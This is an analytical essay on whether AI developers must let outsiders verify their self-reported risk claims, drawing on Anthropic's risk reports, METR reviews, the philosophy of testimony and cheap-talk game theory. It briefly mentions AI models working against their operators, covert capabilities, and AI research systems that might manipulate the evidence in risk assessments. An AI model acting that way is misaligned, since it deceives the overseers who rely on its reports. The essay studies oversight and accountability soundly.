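# Whether AI developers' duty to disclose risk includes letting outsiders check their claims

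## What AI developers disclose about risk, and what it means to check it

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also publish much of what outsiders know about how dangerous those models are. They write that a model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or that it might work against the people who run it, a failure that researchers call misalignment. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, designs the tests, runs them, interprets the results and chooses what to publish. Its statements about the model's dangers, the model's safeguards or its own safety practice are self-reported risk claims. Most people who have to act on these claims cannot test them.

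If AI developers owe the public information about risk, is publishing it enough, or must they also give outsiders the access they need to check whether it is true?

### What developers publish, and for whom

In a safety framework, a company states in advance which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates its first framework to September 2023, and the research institute GovAI credits Anthropic as the first company to publish one (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The ninth version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. The policy is voluntary, though laws such as California's SB 53 now add their own requirements. Most examples here come from Anthropic's documents, and other developers' practice may differ.

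A system card describes how a particular model behaved in tests. In a risk report, a developer argues, with evidence, how large the risks from its models are. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some it uses only internally. Each report must set out the specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do, the protections in place, and a judgment on whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

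Material is routinely redacted, or removed, from these reports before publication. Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting include legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy, and it promises to mark each cut. The contents list of its first risk report, from February 2026, includes an appendix whose title is redacted. Under Anthropic's policy, a report is "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree with its conclusions. Senior company officers, the board or a trust that helps oversee the company decide whether a report meets that description.

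Many different people must make decisions based on these claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers, and notes that some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by refusing to cover AI-related harm at all. In October 2026, ahead of its first public sale of shares, Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press article *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress pressed Anthropic for a full timeline of three cybersecurity incidents and complained that it had declined to give them information they had already requested. People who have never bought an AI product or read a system card also have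 a stake in these claims, because they too would suffer from an engineered epidemic.

### Epistemic asymmetry

Epistemic asymmetry is the gap between what a developer knows about a risk and what the people exposed to it know or could find out. A landlord who knows that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide has to tell the tenant, partly because the gas has no smell and the tenant cannot detect it without special equipment. A tenant who is unaware of the leak cannot decide whether to move out, open a window or call an engineer in response. The argument for a duty to disclose AI risk is similar. The developer creates the danger and knows about it, while the people exposed to it can neither discover it nor protect themselves from something they have never heard of.

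Outsiders sometimes lack basic facts about a developer's models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that was somewhat more capable than its best earlier one and that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders could not have tested the model and had little chance of knowing it existed. Even when a developer publishes a test result, outsiders can lack the information they need to judge it. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the exact test conditions, or enough to tell whether the result holds in other settings and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Much of the material also takes an expert to interpret.

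The boiler comparison starts to fail here, because a tenant who doubts the landlord can buy a detector, while the recipient of an AI risk claim usually has no equivalent. The developer has something to disclose because it knows things the recipient does not, so the same gap that makes disclosure useful also stops the recipient from checking it. A claim is verifiable if someone other than its maker can test it against evidence the maker does not control. Game theorists call a claim "cheap talk" if no such test exists and its maker gives up nothing by making it.

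Anthropic accepts much of this. In the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that it owes the public "an honest accounting" and does not expect anyone to take its progress on faith. But in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let assessors from outside the company see this information and check its claims, to "close the gap" between their understanding and its own. The public would still lack the information, but it would have the assessors' word as well as Anthropic's.

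### Four kinds of claim

"Checking a risk claim" covers several quite different jobs. Imagine that an invented developer releases a model along with these four sentences:

- The model cannot guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus.
- Our filter blocks 99 out of 100 requests for that kind of guidance.
- We completed every test that our policy requires before we released the model.
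- The risk of catastrophe from this model is low.

The sentence about the virus is a claim about capability, and testers can check it by trying to get the model to do what the developer says it can't. One clear success refutes the claim. Failures support it only to the extent that the testers tried hard, which is difficult to establish even from inside the company. Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of many answers, and a model tested without them can look weaker than it is. Brundage and colleagues give a suitably modest sample conclusion for a light audit, which reports only that in three weeks of testing the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

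Checking a claim about a safeguard requires both an attack on it and evidence of where it is running, which is easier to forget. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not operate on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. The Next Web, drawing on the August risk report, put the scale at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. A claim such as "our filter blocks 99 out of 100" might still have been accurate wherever the filter was on, and an outsider with a subscription could have attacked the filter on the public product for the whole eleven months without discovering the gap.

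Checking a claim about what a company did requires records or witnesses. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic admitted to finishing a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. Outsiders could not have discovered this small lapse by prompting a model, but they could have found it by reading dated test logs or talking to the people who ran the tests.

The overall judgement is the hardest of the four to check, because it is an argument with many parts. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides the case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, two of them with four sub-claims each. Experiments can provide direct evidence on some of these, such as the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It is hard to say what experiment would settle another, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient,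 meaning that it has not overlooked some important way for things to go wrong. The final rating also has no unit of measurement. In that report, Anthropic moved its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" to reflect uncertainty, while stating, as The Next Web recounts, that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" is premature given the state of the science, since companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

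An assessor can therefore accept a risk report's conclusion but dispute one of its premises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

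In practice the kinds overlap. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research ability could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so the company based its capability finding, and therefore its risk finding, mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Much of the evidence for a claim about what a model can do was employees' opinion.

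### The ladder of access

The access a developer gives outside assessors limits what they can check. The levels of access below run from what any reader has to what only insiders normally have.

| Access | What the assessor has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Frameworks, system cards, redacted risk reports | Finding gaps and contradictions in the developer's argument |
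| Black-box access | The ability to send a model inputs and see its outputs | Testing the product as customers meet it |
| Black-box access with safeguards removed | The same, with the filters off | Telling what the model can do apart from what the filters stop |
| White-box access | The model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its internal activity | Looking for abilities or aims that do not appear in the outputs |
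| Training data and methods | What the model learned from, and what its training rewarded | Finding out whether test questions, or practice for the tests, were part of the training |
| Internal records and staff interviews | Test logs, incident reports, records of decisions, employees | Comparing what the company did with what it published |

The last two steps together make up internal access. Removing the safeguards helps testers tell whether a model refuses because it lacks the knowledge or because a filter blocks the answer. The filter would not stop a thief who stole the weights. Access to the training data matters because a high score on a safety test means little if the model has already seen the test, which does happen. Anthropic had one of its models review a draft of the August report, and the criticisms Anthropic published included that some evaluations had leaked into the training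 data, according to The Next Web.

The order of the ladder's steps is only approximate, since somebody checking whether a company met its own deadlines needs the top step but doesn't need access to the model. Some reviews also fall between steps. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, so they had more text than the public but no independent evidence to check it against. What assessors see also does not automatically reach anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR gained far deeper access that autumn, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative.

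Access also takes money and time. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, based on the auditors' access, their independence and the length of the work. The lightest level relies on black-box testing and a few internal documents. They guess, "with very high uncertainty", that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the two most thorough levels would cost several million dollars a year.

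### Deception and honest error

A developer's claim is worth checking because the developer may be misleading its readers, or it may believe the claim and be wrong.

Developers have a motive to deceive because they earn money by releasing models. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Short of lying, a developer can report the flattering tests and leave out the others, and someone who only reads the report has little protection against this. thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", but rereading the 186 pages would not have tested that assumption.

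A developer can misjudge risk without meaning to mislead anyone. When Anthropic wrote its February 2026 report, the contractor platforms were still running without filters, and it had not thought of them as a source of risk. It has since revised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and The Next Web quotes its admission that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Anthropic was also slow to notice the incidents that Congress asked about, the earliest of which took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic started going through its test transcripts on July 23, two days after its competitor OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Neither episode proves that an outside assessor would have caught the fault sooner, but both make it hard to argue that a sincere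 developer doesn't need one.

A developer's claims may be wrong because of error or deception, and the two call for different checks. A competent review of the developer's own material may be enough to catch errors, and an honest company has every reason to want one. If the company may be deceiving people, its material may be misleading, so the assessor needs evidence that the company did not select. Brundage and colleagues build this distinction into their levels of audit. The two lighter levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, because the auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The threat of a fine may discourage lying, but it cannot help a company that does not know it is wrong.

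Anthropic warns in its policy that as AI systems take over more of the research behind risk assessments, those systems might manipulate the evidence. The developer would then unknowingly pass on its own model's deception.

### How the evidence is ordered

Whether a duty to inform extends to checking is primarily a moral question, so moral argument comes first. Game theory follows, with results on when people can learn anything from a claim they cannot check, and then experiments and records from other industries, where companies have been making claims about their own products for much longer. The evidence from AI consists of tests of how much assessors find at different steps of the ladder, comparisons between published claims and what outsiders could establish, and accounts from assessors whom companies let in. Technical methods for checking a claim without exposing secrets come next, followed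 by the laws and pledges that already apply. Whether the public reads or understands risk reports is a separate matter.

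## Does a duty to inform include a duty to let others check?

The case for answering yes has four steps:

1. Developers owe the public information about risk because of epistemic asymmetry: they know about dangers that the people exposed to them cannot discover.
2. Only narrowing that gap discharges a duty that rests on it.
3. A statement that nobody else can check, from a party with an interest in being believed, does not narrow the gap.
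4. So the duty to inform includes a duty to make the claims verifiable.

People can reasonably reject any of the first three. Philosophers have argued longest over the third, under the heading of testimony, or how anyone can know something just from being told it. They mostly had doctors, scientists, schools and charities in mind, so applying their views to AI developers means extending them.

### Why the developer owes anything

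Knowing more than other people does not by itself create a duty to tell them. An astronomer who knows more than the neighbours about exploding stars has no duty to tell them. The landlord in the boiler example owes the tenant a warning because the landlord owns the boiler and the tenant breathes the gas. Premise 1 therefore also requires that the developer makes the hazard and that other people, many of whom never agreed to it, bear the risk.

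Someone could instead base the duty to inform on something like a promise. Anthropic's policy commits it to regular risk reports, and on this view it owes them because it said it would write them. The basis of a duty determines what fulfills it, so publishing would fulfill a promise to publish, and the developer wouldn't also have to let outsiders check its claims. But then a developer that had promised nothing would owe nothing, and few people would excuse a landlord for staying silent about carbon monoxide just because the lease didn't mention it.

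### Is a true and complete statement enough?

The main objection to premise 2 is that duties govern what people do, and nobody can have a duty to change what someone else believes. A witness who tells the court the whole truth has kept the oath even if the jury believes none of it. If developers had a duty to make the public better informed, the public could prevent them from ever fulfilling it by refusing to believe them.

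That objection defeats premise 2 if "narrowing the gap" means making people believe the truth. But a duty can require more than making a statement without requiring that anyone believe it. A landlord who leaves a full and honest warning behind the radiator has still failed the tenant, because the landlord must do whatever would put a reasonable tenant in a position to know. Premise 2 survives if it means that developers must likewise give recipients a real opportunity to close the gap, through conduct that can include handing over test logs as well as publishing. If recipients then ignore that opportunity, the developer has done its part.

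In *Informing and communicating*, a chapter of their book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2012) argue that informing is something one agent does in relation to another, and that the act can go wrong even when every sentence is true. People tend to picture information instead as a kind of stuff that one party holds and passes to another, which is why publishing it can seem to be enough. A reviewer of Manson and O'Neill identifies intelligibility, relevance, accuracy and honesty as the norms they apply to informing.

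Onora O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, contain the plainest statement of the demand that an audience be able to assess what it hears. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from the lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and run some checks on that source. Consent to an operation or a mortgage can be a basis for trust if the person consenting gets "information whose accuracy they can check and assess for themselves". She recalls that Socrates refused to write his philosophy down because a written text reaches readers who can't question its author. Someone reading a risk report likewise can't ask which tests the company ran but left out of it.

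O'Neill does not value disclosure for its own sake, so she would give a developer no credit for the length of its report. She thinks secrecy damages trust much less than deception does, and that openness can even encourage deception, because people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth".

Her argument still doesn't settle premise 2. She most stresses the obligation not to deceive, and a developer that believes everything it publishes has met it. She says that a passer-by who mistakenly gives a stranger wrong directions has deceived nobody. The stranger is still as lost as if the passer-by had lied. If developers owed disclosure only because lying is wrong, sincerity would be enough. But premise 1 bases the duty on what exposed people can't find out, and a sincere error leaves them no better informed than a lie does, so the developer has a reason to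 let someone look for its mistakes.

### Learning from what people say

Taken literally, premise 3 is hard to believe. Almost everyone knows their date of birth only because an interested party told them. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) describes two philosophers who build a theory on cases like this. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept what someone presents as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Richard Foley thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no special evidence that they are reliable. If they are right, the recipient of a risk report may believe it without checking it.

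Both treat trust as a default that can be overturned. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the voice until he looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A financial interest is also a reason for doubt, though a much weaker one than a blindfold. Goldman cites research by Mark Friedberg and colleagues on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have sponsored studies only of their most promising drugs, in which case the researchers could have reported every result honestly, but a reader who has only the published papers cannot tell whether this happened.

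The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues in "Against Gullibility" (1994) and later work that hearers shouldn't trust speakers by default. They need their own grounds for thinking a speaker sincere and competent, though in ordinary conversation they may gather these quickly and hardly notice. A stranger giving directions to the station has no motive to lie and probably knows the way. A developer reporting on its own model has a motive to reassure, and its competence is also in question because the science is young. On Fricker's view, recipients don't have to test the claim itself if they have good grounds for trusting the speaker, such as a long record of accurate reports. But those grounds have to come from somewhere other than the speaker, and it is hard to see where outsiders would get them if they can check nothing the developer says.

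In "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), the American philosopher Richard Moran objects to treating a person's words as evidence in the way that a footprint or a thermometer reading is. On his account, someone who tells you something assures you that it is true and takes responsibility for that, and believing them means accepting the assurance. This view is more favorable to developers, because people can give assurances even when they have an interest in the outcome. People selling houses, for example, give assurances about roofs, and buyers rely on them.

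The buyer will find out when it rains, though. If nobody could ever discover that a developer's assurance was false, the developer would have accepted a responsibility that it would never have to meet, and the assurance would be worth correspondingly little. So checking matters on Moran's account too. Fricker's hearer needs independent grounds before believing, while Moran's hearer can believe first, provided that someone, not necessarily the hearer, could eventually hold the speaker to account. Moran might not accept this extension of his view. His account also deals better with a speaker's good faith than with their competence. A developer that sincerely vouches for a filter, unaware that someone has switched it off on some platforms, has taken full responsibility for a false statement.

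Admissions of failure inform people even when outsiders can't check them, and premise 3 has to allow for this. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters on the contractor platforms, outsiders could not verify the account but had little reason to doubt it, since companies don't usually invent their own embarrassing failures. A company that admits one failure may be holding back something worse, but people still learn something they did not know. The premise should cover only claims that serve the speaker's interest, which for a developer are mostly reassurances.

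### What a layperson has to go on

John Hardwig, another American philosopher, would say that this asks too much. In papers from 1985 and 1991, he argued that laypeople rely on experts blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons and could not judge them anyway. He thought laypeople could still gain knowledge this way, and that scientists who depend on colleagues in other fields are in the same position. Because he doubted that peer review and replication could catch every fraud, he also thought researchers' character mattered a good deal. On this view, it is normal for people to trust specialists, including AI developers, without checking their claims.

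Goldman replies that a layperson can lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reason to think they are good. He considers someone choosing between two experts who disagree, and lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings of the experts by people qualified to rate them, the experts' interests, and their track records. Someone who receives a risk report can try to use all five to assess it.

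Goldman doubts that laypeople can learn much from an expert's arguments directly, since most of the premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. Laypeople can sometimes learn indirectly, by watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, although Goldman warns that a polished performance can mislead. A risk report contains plenty of argument but no opponent, and a critic who wanted to challenge it would usually have to work without the raw results. Opening a developer's files would not give Goldman's laypeople the training they lack. But many readers of risk reports are machine-learning researchers who already have that training, and a developer could give them the evidence they need.

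Agreement among experts adds evidence only if the experts are to some degree independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers provide no more evidence than one. More precisely, he argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

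In a hypothetical case, a reader starts with even odds that a model's risk is low. The developer would publish a "low" rating 90% of the time if the risk were low and 45% of the time if it were not, so seeing that rating raises the reader's odds to 2 to 1. A reviewer then endorses the rating. If the reviewer would endorse 80% of such ratings whether they were true or false, the odds stay at 2 to 1, however eminent the reviewer is. If the reviewer has examined the test logs and would endorse 80% of true ratings but only 20% of false ones, the odds rise to 8 to 1.

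A review based on the developer's own text falls between those two cases. Goldman allows that someone who checks another expert's reasons for missed objections adds some independent weight. In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues could catch a bad inference this way, but not a misreported result.

Ratings by other experts, including degrees and accreditation, depend on agreement within a field about its methods and basic facts. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, the assessment of catastrophic AI risk has little such agreement so far. A credential can show that an assessor understands machine learning. Goldman also mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had many credentials but rather little proven expertise.

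Evidence about interests is the easiest of the five to get, and a developer's commercial interest is well known. Goldman's layperson can respond to bias in one of two experts by believing the other, but a recipient of a risk report who discounts the developer's claims has nobody equally well informed to turn to. Outside assessors have interests too. Goldman's example of a compromised expert is a witness whom one side hires repeatedly and whose next job depends on testifying strongly in the current case. An assessor who needs the developer's next invitation is in much the same position. Goldman also warns of whole research fields that overstate their evidence to attract funding, and developers could make that charge against researchers whose grants depend on AI being dangerous.

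Goldman thinks track records are probably the best evidence a layperson can have, because claims that only experts can judge today may become obvious to anyone later. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Claims about catastrophic risk can hardly ever be checked this way. If one model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe over a year and another carries 10%, the chance of a year without catastrophe is 99% for the first and 90% for the second. Such a year is therefore only 1.1 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

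Smaller claims, such as that a filter was running or that the company finished its tests on time, do eventually prove true or false. These could give recipients a track record on which to judge the large claims that nobody can test. The record that outsiders have for Anthropic, including the late evaluations of 2024 and the missing contractor filters, comes largely from Anthropic's own admissions. Anthropic deserves credit for its candour, but its own account can include only the lapses that the company noticed and chose to mention. Access to dated logs would therefore be worth having even if nobody could verify the overall risk rating.

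Without access, then, a recipient can establish little beyond the developer's bias. A "low" rating still carries some information if the developer would sometimes have published a "high" one, so "does little to narrow" would be safer in premise 3 than "does not narrow". The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also has a gap, because verifiability might not be the only way to make a self-interested developer more credible. The developer could also stake something it would lose if it were wrong.

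### When openness does damage

Even if checking is valuable, demands for it could make experts worse at their work. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, begins with O'Neill's observation that people under scrutiny invent presentable reasons for what they do, and thinks she understated the harm. Experts may also change what they do, acting only on reasons that outsiders will accept. Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, it relied heavily on a single measure, how little a charity spent on staff and administration. Donors found the measure sensible, and charities competed on it until some had too few staff to do their work properly.

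A developer that had to defend every safety judgement in public would have a similar reason to prefer tests with clear scores to the opinions of people who had worked with a model for months. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees looks like weak evidence to outsiders, but Nguyen's argument is a reason to hesitate before dismissing it, because the employees may have noticed something that no benchmark measures. They may also have been wrong, or inclined to give a convenient answer. Nguyen concedes that corruption and subtle expertise can look the same to a non-expert.

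Nguyen mainly criticises openness toward the general public, especially through simple metrics. In Nguyen's view, openness toward other experts does less damage, and close oversight can be justified where the stakes are high and corruption is a serious threat. Oversight is also easier to justify where the experts' knowledge doesn't cover their whole task. Nguyen discusses COMPAS, software that courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend, and points out that the people who build such systems have no special expertise in fairness. Similarly, knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk of an epidemic the public should accept. These points favour showing a developer's evidence to competent outsiders.

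Even then, two problems remain. Outside experts don't share the insiders' history and may misread what they see. And if an expert does the checking, the public has to decide whether to trust that expert. Nguyen compares them to regulators, who can come to favor the industry they regulate, sometimes because they hope to work in it later. Assessors who are closer to a developer will understand it better, but the public will have less reason to rely on them.

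The Cambridge philosopher Stephen John challenges the duty of disclosure itself. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. In his view, the public has a mistaken "folk philosophy of science". Many people expect proper science to be free of quarrels and value judgements, so they may reject a true, well-supported conclusion when they see how climate researchers really work. Openness would then leave them knowing less. If that happened with AI risk, an obligation based on the gap in knowledge between developers and the public could favour concealment.

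Several philosophers have replied to John. Moore (2018) cites a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore takes the survey as a reminder that experts often distrust laypeople, and thinks this matters at least as much as laypeople's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, counts John among the "epistemic paternalists" and rejects his position. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, applies John's arguments to journalism and finds them weak there.

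The decisive difference for developers is that concealment could just as easily protect a false belief as a true one. John can assume that the climate scientists' conclusion is true because many research groups have reached it independently, so hiding their quarrels protects a true belief. When a company reports on a model that only it has examined, outsiders have no comparable grounds for assuming that the report is right. John's worry also concerns audiences with a naive idea of science, so it gives no reason to hide the messiness of research from an assessor who knows that it is normal.

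### Who must be able to check

O'Neill gives two answers in her lectures. When discussing consent, she says people should be able to check information for themselves. When discussing accountability, she says professionals should answer to independent people with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it". Few members of the public could check a claim about a model's weights under any arrangement, so for most AI risk claims only the second answer is workable. Some recipients, such as insurers and legislatures, fall in between because they can hire people able to judge technical evidence, if the developer lets them see it.

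Having assessors check developers' claims helps the public only if the public can judge the assessors. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* treats audit as indirect evidence, because someone who can't judge a company's performance can still learn that a competent auditor has examined it. Audit should give the company a reason to behave well and help outsiders decide whether to trust the company. O'Neill thinks many systems of accountability do the first badly and the second worse, because the evidence they produce is unintelligible to anyone outside the profession. She rejects the easy solution of "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters".

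An assessor's report on a developer would need to state what the assessor saw, what it asked for but did not get, who chose it, who paid, and whether the developer could alter the text. Ordinary readers can use these facts without knowing anything about machine learning. This partly answers Nguyen's point that the question of trust just moves up a level. Readers must still decide whether to trust the assessor, but it is easier to judge whether an assessor was independent than whether a model is dangerous. O'Neill accepts that at some point people have to trust without a further check, since every guard would otherwise need another guard.

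### Three strengths of the duty

The weakest duty to let others check would only require developers not to interfere with independent researchers, while the strongest would require them to give researchers in general access to their models and records.

| Strength of the duty | What the developer must do | What it needs from the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Non-obstruction | Not block or punish good-faith research on its models | A duty of sincere disclosure |
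| Admitting assessors | Give qualified outsiders enough access to test its claims, and let them report what they find | Premises 1 to 3, as amended |
| Open access | Let researchers at large examine models, data or records | Premises 1 to 3, and a reason why admitting assessors is not enough |

Even people who reject premise 2 and think a sincere statement is enough are committed to a duty not to obstruct outside checks. A landlord who says the boiler is safe and then takes away the tenant's detector has done something worse than fail to help. A developer that advertises its filter and closes the accounts of researchers who test it does the same, and its sincerity becomes hard to believe. But leaving researchers alone lets them test only what they can reach by themselves, which is mostly the public product, not Model 2 or the unfiltered contractor platforms.

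The duty to admit assessors depends on premise 3, because if a developer's word were good enough, there would be no need to let anyone in. It also depends on the amended premise 2, because admitting assessors is a positive act that requires money and staff time, and a developer that owed only a true statement could decline. The access has to suit the claim. Goldman's point about independence also limits what counts as fulfilling the duty. If the developer picks a sympathetic reviewer, selects the evidence and edits the result, recipients have little reason to think the reviewer would have disagreed with a false claim, so the endorsement gives them almost no further reason to believe it.

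The premises give open access less support. It would allow more researchers to examine the same evidence independently, and no developer could choose them all. But Nguyen's worry about hostile or careless readers applies fully to open access, and some material needs to stay secret. An argument from epistemic asymmetry requires only enough checking to give recipients good grounds for belief, and a few competent assessors whose independence the public can judge might provide that. If no such assessors exist, or if they disagree and nobody else can examine the evidence, the same argument starts to favour wider access.

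## When claims that cannot be checked carry information: results from game theory

In game theory, "cheap talk" is a technical term for talk that has no direct effect on what anyone gains or loses. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call the view that it must be worthless "a verbal confusion". Listeners act on what they hear, so a speaker who suffers when they act on bad information has a reason to tell the truth, and listeners can sometimes learn from what that speaker says.

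In one example, an employer must decide which of two jobs to give an applicant called Sally. One job suits an able person and the other a less able one. If Sally would be bored in a job that is too easy and miserable in one that is too hard, she will say truthfully how able she is, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will always claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

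AI developers probably fall between the two. A developer suffers if a model it called safe causes a disaster. But it keeps the profits from release while other people would bear much of the damage, so it would like them to worry somewhat less than the facts warrant.

### What a biased developer can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this intermediate case. A sender who knows a number that matters to both sides sends a message about it to a receiver, who then acts. The model is in equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one.

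Suppose a model's risk lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the value. The recipient wants an accurate estimate, while the developer wants the estimate to be 0.1 below the true value. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and the one it wants, and both sides know about the developer's bias.

The developer can't credibly report exact numbers. If recipients believed them, a developer with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. If recipients learned to add 0.1, it would report 0.3, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument assumes a message must have a precise meaning. If only a few messages are available, the smallest possible understatement may be too large to be tempting.

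So suppose there are just two messages, "below c" and "above c". The recipient's best estimate is the middle of whichever interval the developer names, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly c must be indifferent between the messages, or developers just to one side of the line would switch. It wants an estimate of c − 0.1, which must therefore be halfway between the two estimates on offer:

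c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

This gives c = 0.7. The recipient estimates the risk at 0.35 after the message "below 0.7" and at 0.85 after "above 0.7". A developer with a risk of 0.75 would like the recipient to believe 0.65. Since 0.85 is closer to 0.65 than 0.35 is, the developer does better by admitting that the risk is above 0.7.

A third message would not fit. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) shows that each interval in the model must differ in length from the next by four times the bias. Here the difference is 0.4 and the longer interval is on the low-risk side, so lengths of 0.7 and 0.3 fill the scale exactly. Three intervals would need lengths of more than 0, more than 0.4 and more than 0.8, which add up to more than 1. If the bias were 0.05, three messages would fit, with cut-offs at about 0.53 and 0.87. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two messages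 don't fit, so the developer can convey nothing about the risk.

Two messages still reduce the recipient's expected squared error by 63% compared with none. Because the recipient allows for the developer's bias, the developer's average loss equals the recipient's plus a constant, so the developer benefits too. It would do better still if it could prove the exact number. A purely selfish developer can therefore have a reason to want outside checks, at least before it knows what they will find.

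The reassuring message is also the vaguer one. "Below 0.7" covers most of the risk scale, while "above 0.7" covers less than a third of it. Smith observes in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes on corporate disclosure, that companies in this model give more precise information when they are doing badly. A "low" rating from a mildly biased developer would give recipients some information, but it would cover a wide range of risks, some of them uncomfortably high.

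### How far this helps with real developers

Many recipients face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to insure a developer or let it release a model. Smith shows that the sender's bias can then distort the outcome. Suppose the recipient will accept any model whose expected risk is below 0.5. The developer still wants the estimate to be 0.1 too low, so it says "acceptable" whenever the true risk is below 0.6. Models that get this message have an average risk of 0.3, so the recipient is right to accept them. But they include models with risks between 0.5 and 0.6, which the recipient would have refused if it had known their true risk.

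If the developer always wants the lowest possible estimate, the recipient learns nothing about the level of risk. Smith proves this by noting that if two messages led to different estimates, every developer would send the one that led to the lower estimate.

Comparisons can sometimes be credible even then. Wolitzky describes a model by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants to sell either one. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A developer that wanted all its model's dangers to look small might likewise be believed if it said the model was more dangerous in cybersecurity than in biology. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because even a slight preference for favouring one item could determine what the sender says. A developer that expected tighter regulation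 of biological risks would have such a preference.

Speaking to several audiences can also make a sender more honest. Smith discusses a 1994 model by Frank Gigler, in which a company wants investors to think demand is strong and a competitor to think it is weak. Neither audience could learn anything from a private statement, but a public one can be informative because an exaggeration that helps the company with one audience hurts it with the other. An AI developer may want investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless, which gives it some reason to be honest in public about the model's capabilities. It has no such reason to be honest about its safeguards, because it wants both audiences to believe they work.

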